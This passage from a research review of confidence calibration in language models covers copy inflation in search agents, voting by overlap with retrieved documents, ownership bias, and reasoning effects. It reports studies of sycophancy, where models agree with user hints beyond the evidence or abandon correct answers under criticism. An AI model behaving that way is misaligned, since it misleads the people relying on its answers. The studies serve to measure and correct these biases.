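| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (always the same) | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku thus counted three identical reports almost as if they were independent. If both sources agree and the starting probability is 0.5, the exact answer at full correlation is 0.78, while Haiku's weight gives about 0.97. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.01 of the exact weight at both middle levels. GPT-6 Luna moved too little from the starting probability. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering and Haiku and Luna did not, so reasoning may explain some of the difference.

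Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent, because following the instruction then meant discarding good evidence. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly on independent reports, and their answers got worse.

Real documents don't include information about how their errors correlate. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary reading, in which four models judged whether to accept a claim from news reports. The figures are the shares of claims the models accepted.

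| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Three copies and a note that they share a source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Three different wordings | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 to both outlets and repetition. Exact copies mostly did not sway Gemini Pro, but it accepted every claim when the wording varied. After the note about a shared source, it rejected every claim, including true ones, although it had accepted 64% of claims when given one report. It apparently treated the note as a sign that the claim was false. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that similarly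 found that paraphrases of one document changed models' answers more readily than the same number of different documents. Removing exact duplicates from search results would not solve this problem.

### Copy inflation in search agents

A search agent is a language model that answers a question over many steps by running searches and reading the pages they return. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) use the term "copy inflation" for the excess confidence of tokens copied from those pages.

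Kook and colleagues studied its effect on voting. Engineers often run an agent several times on one question and take a vote over the answers, giving more weight to confident runs. The study used eight runs and weighted them with a method called DeepConf. For each token the model writes, DeepConf measures how strongly the model concentrates its probability on a few candidates. It averages this measure over every stretch of 1,024 tokens and scores the run by its lowest average.

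The main experiment used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search model from Alibaba, on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. To identify copied tokens, Kook and colleagues lowercased each token, removed punctuation and checked whether the result appeared anywhere in the documents the run had retrieved. Copied tokens had a mean log-probability 0.50 nats (natural-log units) higher than the rest, which corresponds to a probability about 1.65 times as high.

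By the same test, the agents copied 93% of their content tokens in the median run. They did not necessarily quote that much, because the retrieved text is long and most common words and word fragments will occur in it somewhere. But common words do not explain the gap in confidence, which grew to 0.54 nats when they were excluded and to 0.62 nats for tokens of eight or more characters.

The gap was positive in all six model families but ranged widely, from 0.04 nats for a DeepSeek model to 0.69 for Tongyi on another benchmark. In the same comparison, Tongyi's gap on BrowseComp-Plus was only 0.11, so the figure of 0.50 is not a stable estimate even for one agent and benchmark.

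A gap of any size could also arise because the words in the documents are easier to predict anyway. To test this, Kook and colleagues had the model score the same answer tokens from 100 runs twice, once with the documents in the context and once with a short placeholder for each document. Removing the documents lowered the log-probability of copied tokens by 0.221 nats on average and that of other tokens by 0.106. The documents therefore raised copied tokens by about 0.115 nats more than the rest, or 12% in probability. This supports a causal effect, but one much smaller than the headline gap. The estimate may be too low, because the agent's own notes stayed in the context and probably repeated names from the documents.

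In another intervention, they left the documents in place and recomputed DeepConf without the copied tokens. Weighted voting works only if runs on the same question get different scores, but as copying increased, the share of score variation within questions fell from 0.39 to 0.20. Masking the copied tokens raised this share in eight of ten combinations of model and benchmark, though not for Tongyi on BrowseComp-Plus.

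The restored differences were of little use, as AUROC fell in nine of the ten combinations and ended below 0.5, worse than chance, in seven. Kook and colleagues conclude that the information about correctness is in the copied tokens themselves. This is what one would expect if part of the confidence in those tokens is deserved, because deleting them then removes the deserved confidence along with the inflation. An agent that has found the right page can copy the right answer from it, and the confidence gap was larger in correct runs (0.61 nats) than in wrong ones (0.38).

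Kook and colleagues also grouped questions by how many of the eight runs answered them correctly. On questions that no run got right, the average DeepConf score was still 87% of the highest average score. Across 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, this figure ranged from 82% to 97%. These percentages are not probabilities of being right. DeepConf scores vary within a narrow range, so they can stay close to the peak and still rank runs fairly well. DeepConf's AUROC was 0.837 in the main experiment, although the masking experiment started from only 0.67 for the same agent and benchmark. The agents did not attempt the same questions without documents, so we don't know how much of the high confidence on questions that no run got right comes from copying.

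### Weighting answers by their overlap with the documents

Kook and colleagues propose ignoring the token probabilities and checking the answer against the documents. Their method, retrieval-grounded voting, gives run $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \max_{d \in D_i} \frac{|T(P_i) \cap T(d)|}{|T(P_i)|}$$

Here $P_i$ is the agent's final answer with its written explanation, $D_i$ is the set of documents it retrieved, and $T$ gives the set of distinct words in a text, excluding very common ones. If $P_i$ has 50 such words and the best-matching document contains 10 of them, the weight is 0.2. The calculation takes well under a millisecond and requires no access to the model.

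Averaged over the five models, the accuracy in per cent was:

| Benchmark | Simple majority | DeepConf | Retrieval-grounded voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 70.4 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| GAIA | 80.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| BrowseComp | 49.6 | 51.7 | 55.2 |
| FRAMES | 87.2 | 87.7 | 88.5 |

Retrieval-grounded voting beat DeepConf in 18 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other two. The largest gain was for Tongyi on BrowseComp-Plus, where accuracy on 830 questions rose from 65.7% to 71.1%. Most of that gain came from 122 questions where only one or two of the eight runs were right. Retrieval-grounded voting chose the right answer on 84.4% of these, against 49.2% for DeepConf. Its AUROC for separating correct from wrong runs was 0.908, against 0.837 for DeepConf. The other combinations used at most 150 questions each, so a difference of one percentage point is only one or two questions.

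Kook and colleagues replaced the documents to test whether high overlap merely reflected long answers or common vocabulary. With the original documents, overlap averaged 0.080 higher in correct runs than in wrong runs. Using documents from a different question reduced the difference to 0.025, and using random words reduced it to 0.002. The score therefore depends on the match between the answer and documents about the question. Most of the difference came from numbers and names.

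They also paired each answer with documents that another run had retrieved for the same question. The difference stayed at 0.080, which they explain by noting that runs on the same question retrieve many of the same relevant pages. The unchanged difference also means that a run scores well if its text resembles any good page on the subject, whether or not it took its answer from the pages it read.

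None of these controls tests whether the documents are true. If a document gives a false date and the agent repeats it, the overlap is as high as it would be for a true date. In the ten-answer example, the method measures whether a document supports A but does not estimate how often such documents are right. It works on these benchmarks largely because finding the right documents usually leads to the right answer. Correct runs found 94% of the documents the benchmark lists as evidence, while wrong runs found 31%.

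The method chose a wrong answer for 26 of the 616 questions that at least one run got right. In 24 of these cases, the chosen run had found documents on the right subject but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. For instance, one question asked for the colour of a missing child's shirt in a police description. The only correct run answered "Red" and had an overlap of 0.109. Seven runs gave another colour, and six of them scored higher because they quoted at length from reports on the same case.

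Another experiment limited the agents' answers to a name or phrase, which removed the benefit of a long explanation. Among the shortest answers, 99% of the correct ones appeared in the run's own documents, but so did 80% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, finding such an answer in the documents multiplies the odds that it is correct by only 0.99/0.80, or 1.24, which would raise a confidence of 0.50 to 0.55. In this setting, retrieval-grounded voting was no more accurate than DeepConf.

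Kook and colleagues found that the vote did not change when they added up to 16 irrelevant documents to each run. They did not test documents written to mislead, and they note that a poisoned collection would raise the scores of runs that copied from it.

### Answers suggested by a user

A user who writes "I think the answer is B" also puts an answer into the context. The suggestion is evidence for B to the extent that the user tends to be right. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to agree with users more than this evidence justifies.

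*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a direct comparison with Bayes' rule. A Qwen and a Gemma model answered questions with four options after reading a hint from a source with a stated accuracy $r$. The hint should change the log-odds of the suggested option by

$$\Delta = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

If the model starts with 0.25 on each option, its confidence in the suggestion should become $r$, the source's stated accuracy. A source with 25% accuracy is no better than guessing and should have no effect, while a worse source should lower the confidence. On average, both models became more confident in the suggested option even when the stated accuracy was 25% or less. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.9 to the log-odds, but it added only 1.46 in the Qwen model and 0.40 in the Gemma model. The presence of a hint therefore affected confidence much more than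 its stated reliability did.

Models can also give too little weight to what they already know. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this in twelve models by measuring the probability of each answer before and after an outside source proposed one. Let $q$ be the probabilities before and $p$ the probabilities after, with $v$ the proposed answer and $y$ some alternative. They fit the equation

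$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w \log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

where $\phi$ is the push from the evidence and $w$ is the weight on the model's earlier view. Bayes' rule requires $w = 1$. On arithmetic problems, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65 in every model they measured.

A low $w$ can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model initially gives the right answer 90 times the probability of a wrong one, and a source then provides evidence that favors the wrong one by a factor of 21. By Bayes' rule, the right answer should still be about 4 times as probable. But if $w$ is 0.4, the initial ratio of 90 shrinks to about 6, and the wrong answer becomes 3.5 times as probable. The models' initial probabilities counted for more when a user proposed the answer than when a tool did, so tool outputs may be riskier.

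Kawada and Kellis also asked the models to check proposed answers separately. On logic problems, models that had correctly judged a proposal to be wrong still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when answering. Answer probability and P(True) can therefore differ sharply for the same suggestion.

One could train models to resist suggestions, but a suggestion may be correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that methods that reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to other information in the context. *BASIL* (2025) measures the two separately by comparing a model's change of belief with the change Bayes' rule requires. Sycophancy increased the error mainly in models that already changed their beliefs too much. Fine-tuning that rewarded Bayesian updates reduced both sycophancy and the error.

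Training a model to agree with wrong answers does not necessarily ruin its calibration on other questions. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that such training raised expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU by 0.006, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

### Labels in worked examples

Prompts often include worked examples, such as five product reviews each followed by "Sentiment: positive" or "Sentiment: negative". The labels can influence the next answer even if the new review is about something else.

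The examples may justifiably have some influence on the answer. Suppose four of the five reviews are positive. If we start by treating every rate of positive reviews as equally likely, the standard estimate of the probability that the next review is positive is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.71. A model that cannot tell whether a vague review is positive could reasonably give "positive" that probability. But this assumes the examples are a random sample. If the person who wrote the prompt picked them because they were clear, their proportions carry no information about the next review.

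In a sentiment prompt, every example repeats the word "Sentiment:" before a label. Induction heads respond to this kind of repeated prefix, so we should expect some label copying even when the proportions of labels in the examples mean nothing. Contextual calibration tries to estimate and remove this bias by having the model label an input with no content.

An example can also contain the question the model has to answer. It then works like the document in the ten-answer case, and how confident the model should be depends on how often the labels are right.

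### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Under the last of Soudani and colleagues' rules, an unrelated document should leave the model's uncertainty roughly unchanged. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found in *Reasoning Shift* that such a document can raise stated confidence. They placed extracts from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems given to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

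The confidence test used reasoning that the open model Qwen3-32B had written when given only the problem, with the last 64 tokens cut off. The model then rated its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Without any added text, 62.0% of the solutions got the top rating. This rose to 68.0% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the problem and to 90.4% with 16,000 tokens. An earlier, unrelated exchange in the conversation raised it to 78.4%. None of the increase was justified, because the reasoning was identical each time and the added text contained no evidence about the problem.

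The increase was small when converted to probability. The model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, which stand for 80–90% and 90–100%. Using the midpoint of each range, the average confidence rose from about 0.91 to 0.94. When the model gave a number from 0 to 99, it mostly chose 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%. Rodionov and colleagues did not check which ratings matched accuracy better. On problems that a model nearly always solves, a higher rating could be closer to its actual accuracy.

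The added text had a larger effect on how long the models reasoned. With 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before a set of olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning fell from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The largest reduction in reasoning length was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on science questions that followed an unrelated question, and its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

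Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model's first candidate answer, when it normally checks its work. To test whether the added text itself suppressed the checking, Rodionov and colleagues again cut off the end of finished reasoning and let Qwen3-32B continue it. Within the next 64 tokens, the model ended its reasoning 21% of the time when the problem stood alone and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote "Wait", a word that often begins a check, about half as frequently. Higher confidence may make the model stop sooner, but the experiments measured confidence and stopping separately and did not test whether one causes the other.

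Forcing another check recovered some of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written with the plays in its context. The model's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the context, and to 71.8% when the researchers removed the plays before the check.

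## Confidence in an answer the model has already given

When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is of the reply it just wrote, that reply is part of the context, like a retrieved document or a user's hint. A document or hint can add outside information, but a model's own short reply usually can't. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.75 and option B 0.25, then writes "A". Writing "A" adds no information about the question, so the model's confidence in A should still be 0.75.

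A small rise in confidence can be justified after a model has given an answer. The model's probabilities shift with trivial changes in the prompt, so its first answer is a second measurement of the same knowledge. Written-out reasoning can justify a larger rise, because the model may work out something it could not produce immediately. But a bare "A" comes from the same weights as the later confidence rating, so it should count for much less than an independent report.

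### Hiding the first answer

Researchers can ask a language model to make a choice, measure its confidence and then erase its memory of choosing with a small edit to the conversation, which psychologists cannot do with people. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used such an edit in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* to measure how much a visible first answer changes a model's confidence.

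The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two options. They recorded the probability of each option, dividing the logits by 3.3 to calibrate the probabilities. A second prompt repeated the exchange and asked for a final answer. One version of this prompt showed the model's first answer, and the other replaced it with "xx". The second prompt could also include advice from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser so they could choose its answers freely.

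When Gemma's first answer was hidden and it received no advice, its final confidence in that answer differed from its initial confidence by an average of 0.001. When the answer was visible, its confidence rose by an average of 0.21 without any new evidence. Gemma never changed a visible answer unless the advice opposed it. Without advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible.

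Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. Attention could produce a similar effect by copying, because a visible answer is also a token in the context. To test for copying, they asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and inserted the wrong answer as the model's own. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own correct ones.

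That result rules out blind copying. But the task was so easy that Gemma always got it right unaided, so the result doesn't rule out a constant push towards whatever answer is visible. As with entrainment, such a push could matter on a close question and still be too small to make Gemma favour a plainly wrong answer.

Changing the supposed author of the answer gave stronger evidence against simple copying. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed visible answers 33.2% of the time and hidden answers 31.3% of the time. The bias toward keeping a visible answer had disappeared, although entrainment should make a visible answer more probable whoever gave it. The researchers reported only how often the answer changed in this experiment, so a smaller effect on confidence could remain.

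Another experiment tested whether the bias could arise because the model relies more on text in the context than on knowledge in its weights. It used 400 invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so both the first answer and the facts needed to check it were in the context. The bias was about as large as before.

### The same answer as the assistant's or the user's

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ownership bias by placing an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asking the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

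They tested six models, a small and a large instruction-tuned version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on MMLU. For every question they inserted each of the four options, one at a time, so the model rated three wrong answers for every right one. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and on a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives the average increase in confidence when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

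| Reading | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.088 |
| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.195 |
| Verbal scale | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.252 |

All six models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's message. This held for all three confidence measures, but the size of the difference varied widely. On the verbal scale, it was 0.461 for Qwen3 30B and only 0.025 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some wrong answers that got a confidence near 0 in the user's message got up to 0.6 in the assistant's turn. GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with increases of 0.076 in P(True), 0.112 in the percentage and 0.222 on the verbal scale.

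Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign of confidence in it. They contrast this with sycophancy, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. However, the user's message presented the answer as part of a "multiple-choice question (with answer)", so the user never claimed to believe it. The prompts also asked the model to rate "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so the measured bias combines the effects of wording and position.

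### Presenting the model's answer as the user's

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose copying the model's answer into a user message and asking for the confidence there. The method requires no training, and if the model states its confidence as a percentage, the method needs no token probabilities either. The next table gives the average ECE on MMLU at each stage, from the base models to the chat models with the remedy.

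| Model and position of the answer | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Instruction-tuned, without chat format | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Instruction-tuned, in the assistant's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Instruction-tuned, in the user's message | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

As with answer probabilities, instruction tuning caused most of the increase in ECE, adding 0.11 to 0.18. The chat format with the answer in the assistant's turn added another 0.02 to 0.06. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, more than the chat format had added. The move must therefore offset some of the overconfidence from instruction tuning, even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

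Part of the improvement follows from the design. There are three wrong answers for every right one, so the average accuracy is 0.25, and almost any change that lowers an overconfident model's ratings will improve its ECE. A model that rated every option 0.6 would have an ECE of 0.35, and lowering every rating to 0.4 would reduce it to 0.15 without improving the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, so the remedy's effect on that ranking is unknown, but they found that confidence generally did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones.

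Because every option was inserted, most of the "own" answers were not the ones the model would have chosen. When a model chooses an answer, that is at least weak evidence that it favoured it, but this does not hold when a researcher wrote the answer. The MMLU figures may therefore overstate the bias in ordinary use. On an open-ended version of MMLU, where the model rated a single answer, the difference in P(True) was 0.075, about half as large as on the multiple-choice version. But the difference was 0.195 on school mathematics problems, so the multiple-choice format does not create the bias.

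The answer also stays visible in the user's message, where it can still act as a suggestion. Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the reading, the total was 198% to 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when it was in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message removed some of the excess, but measuring the rest requires a score from a context without the answer.

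Engineers can also ask for confidence separately from the answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that this significantly reduced overconfidence on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But a model can be overconfident even when it has no answer to read. In experiments in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Haiku overestimated their performance every time they predicted it before a task, while Claude Sonnet underestimated its own.

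### When advice contradicts the first answer

A model that is too sure of its own visible answer can also give it up too easily. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change of confidence in their latitude experiments with Bayes' rule. If the model gives its first answer a probability $p$ and an adviser with accuracy $r$ picks the other option, the new probability should be

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

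Under Bayes' rule, a model's confidence in an answer should fall from 0.8 to 0.63 when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. With the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after disagreement. In this example, that would take its confidence from 0.8 to 0.37, and the model would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, its confidence rose by only about 1.1 times the correct amount.

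By the formula, a model should keep its first answer whenever its confidence $p$ is greater than the adviser's accuracy $r$. With an adviser of 60% accuracy, it should therefore keep its answer if its confidence is above 0.6, but Gemma kept its answer more than half the time only when its confidence was above about 0.92. That threshold was 0.77 with an adviser of 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question.

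The table combines the two biases. Each figure is the model's average final confidence in its first choice minus the confidence Bayes' rule requires, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
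| Agrees | Visible | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

When the adviser disagreed with a visible answer, the Gemma models were too confident in that answer but also gave the objection too much weight, and the two errors largely cancelled. The larger model's average error of 0.01 is therefore not evidence of good calibration. In GPT-4o, the objection had the stronger effect, and the model abandoned its first answer 83.8% of the time when the answer was visible, nearly as often as when it was hidden (87.9%).

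Kumaran and colleagues argue that ordinary sycophancy does not explain this pattern, since a model that deferred to others would overweight agreement too. They suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential to criticism, but they did not test this. Kawada and Kellis found that models give too little weight to their earlier view. That would explain the excessive drop in confidence after disagreement, but it also predicts too small a rise after agreement, and Gemma's rise was about right.

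### Confidence over several turns

If a visible answer raises a model's confidence, restating it throughout a long conversation might raise confidence further. There is little evidence on this. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, predicted such a rise and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. He followed each question with four neutral prompts in the same conversation, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" As a control, he asked the same question five times in separate conversations.

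Contrary to the prediction, no model's stated confidence rose significantly between the first and fifth turns. Claude's fell by 3.2 percentage points, a statistically significant change, while GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1. Confidence did not change on factual questions, where all three models started close to 100% and had little room to rise. Most of the change came from open-ended questions, on which Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points and GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6.

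These averages rest on very few questions. Harshavardhan, an independent researcher, wrote 150 questions but, for cost reasons, asked each model only 15 of them in the multi-turn test, five of each type. He also doesn't make clear how he measured the change. He says the prompt asking for confidence appeared once in each conversation, at a random position, but the comparison needs a reading at both the first and the fifth turn.

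The study's figures for calibration error are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.355 to 0.629 over the five turns, but it fluctuated and was 0.059 at the fourth. The study scored open-ended questions as right or wrong although they had no single correct answer, and it counted nearly all of Claude's answers to them as wrong. A model that is almost certain of every answer has an ECE of about 0.33 if a third of its answers are scored as wrong and the rest as right. All three models started the multi-turn test with an ECE between 0.33 and 0.36.

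Harshavardhan also found that Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when he repeated the question in separate conversations. Nothing carries over between separate conversations, so the first and second repetitions are the same test, and a fall of that size must come from chance or from the scoring. Harshavardhan instead takes it as a natural improvement that a continuing conversation prevents.

Debates can reveal overconfidence without anyone deciding who is right, because two opponents' chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 policy debates and privately rate their chances of winning after each of three rounds. Both sides tended to expect to win. But each model also read its opponent's arguments, so the debates do not isolate the effect of a model's own earlier text on its confidence.

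### Confidence before the answer is visible

A probability read before the model has written its answer avoids ownership bias, but it would be of little use if it were unrelated to what the model knows or does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this connection in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the calibrated probability of its choice. They then asked the same questions in new prompts, without the first answers, and added a fifth option for declining to answer.

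GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and it was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline when its first-round confidence was 0.1 higher. This effect was roughly ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how accessible the relevant knowledge was in outside sources.

However, confidence was far from a complete predictor of when GPT-4o declined to answer. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.11, where 0 means no improvement over using the overall rate of declining and 1 means perfect prediction. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, only a little above the 63.7% it had scored on all of them. The prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so the model may have declined some questions for reasons unrelated to its own knowledge.

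Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal effect by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted its average activity on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model processed new questions. The model declined to answer between 7.0% and 66.5% of the new questions, depending on the direction. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as the model answered more.

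The vector clearly controls whether the model answers, but it may represent more than confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by how much the model preferred its best answer to declining, so the vector could also contain a direct tendency to answer or decline. In their statistical analysis, a shift in confidence accounts for 67% of the effect, but their measure of confidence includes the probability of declining, which is very close to the behaviour they were trying to explain.

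Confidence stated after the answer is also related to behaviour, but less closely to accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions, then separately rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". For each reading of confidence, he computed

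$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive value means that the reading predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The median across models and datasets was +0.13 for a ten-step verbal scale and +0.20 for a number from 0 to 100, but only +0.02 for the answer probability. The answer probability also identified right answers better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the verbal scale.

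Kumaran points out that a positive value need not mean that the stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, its rating will predict the decision very well even if it predicts correctness poorly. He therefore removed the part of the stated confidence shared with the answer probability. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance.

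This match might arise partly because the model could see its answer both when it rated its confidence and when it decided whether to commit, but that cannot explain all of it. In the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, the model chose whether to decline without its first answer in the context, and its earlier stated confidence still improved predictions of that choice beyond what the answer probability alone could achieve. They also found that the model's internal activity just before it answered contained information about confidence that neither the answer probability nor the stated rating fully captured.

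## Confidence after reasoning and self-correction

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which lets it do more computation than it could for an immediate reply. When a model revises an answer this way, it may compute something new, rule out an option, or repeat itself. Any of these can raise its confidence, but repetition alone does not justify higher confidence.

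Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24. Its first guess is 398, and it gives 408 a probability of only 0.2. It then writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Its confidence in 408 should rise to nearly 1, because the calculation leads to that number. If it had instead written "Let me double-check. Yes, it's 398" without any steps, that text would give no reason for its confidence in 398 to rise.

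### Ruling out an option

Suppose a model gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then decides that A is wrong. If it drops A and divides the other probabilities by 0.6 so that they add up to 1, B gets 0.5, C gets 0.33 and D gets 0.17. B has gained 0.2 although the model found nothing in its favour. The gain is correct if A is certainly wrong.

A fallible check justifies a smaller gain. Suppose the model's check rejects A 90% of the time when A is wrong, but also 30% of the time when A is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A after a rejection is

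$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.9} = 0.18$$

B should then rise to 0.41, not 0.5. If the check rejects A equally often whether it is right or wrong, all four probabilities should not change. A model that keeps dropping options for no good reason will still end up certain, because the last option left gets a probability of 1.

A model may reject its first answer simply because someone asked it to think again. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a Mistral model to reconsider their answers to reasoning questions and statistical puzzles. The second answers were often less accurate overall than the first. The models' decisions to keep or change an answer still carried some information, since they tended to keep right answers more often than wrong ones. In the example above, if a model drops A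 without a reason, its new answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, down from 0.4, but elimination gives it a confidence of 0.5.

### Answer probability after written reasoning

By the time a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually stated the conclusion already. The final answer token is then largely a copy, and its probability measures how well the answer matches the reasoning. To get the model's probability for an answer $a$ to a question $q$, one would have to average over all the reasoning $r$ it might have written:

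$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's possible chains of reasoning conclude A and 40% conclude B, and the final token repeats the stated conclusion with probability 0.99. The average probability of A across runs is about 0.60, but within each run the model gives 0.99 to whichever answer its reasoning reached. The final token's probability leaves out the uncertainty about which chain the model will write.

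Confidence can rise well before the final answer. *TERMINATOR* (2026) aligns many chains of reasoning at the point where the final answer first appears, then averages token confidence across them. Confidence consistently spiked at that point and showed no common pattern elsewhere. The preceding steps may therefore make an answer predictable before the model first states it.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches both with and without reasoning, when the right answer was 2. As the reasoning approached the wrong answer, the model's confidence in that answer rose sharply and ended higher than it had been without reasoning.

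The main tests used four open models and four sets of image questions. Welch and colleagues measured how much a confidence score helps in choosing which answers to discard, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. When the models reasoned, this figure fell for scores based on answer-token probabilities, even where accuracy improved. It fell further in a version of Qwen3-VL 8B that Alibaba had trained to reason. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so the amount of text does not explain the overconfidence.

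Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how reasoning before answering affects calibration in text-only models. Seven models answered the MMLU questions directly, then again after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and the rise was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

Accuracy also rose, so some of the extra confidence was deserved. To separate the rise in confidence from the rise in accuracy, Fu and colleagues looked at the questions where a model chose the same option both times. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

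| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, with reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
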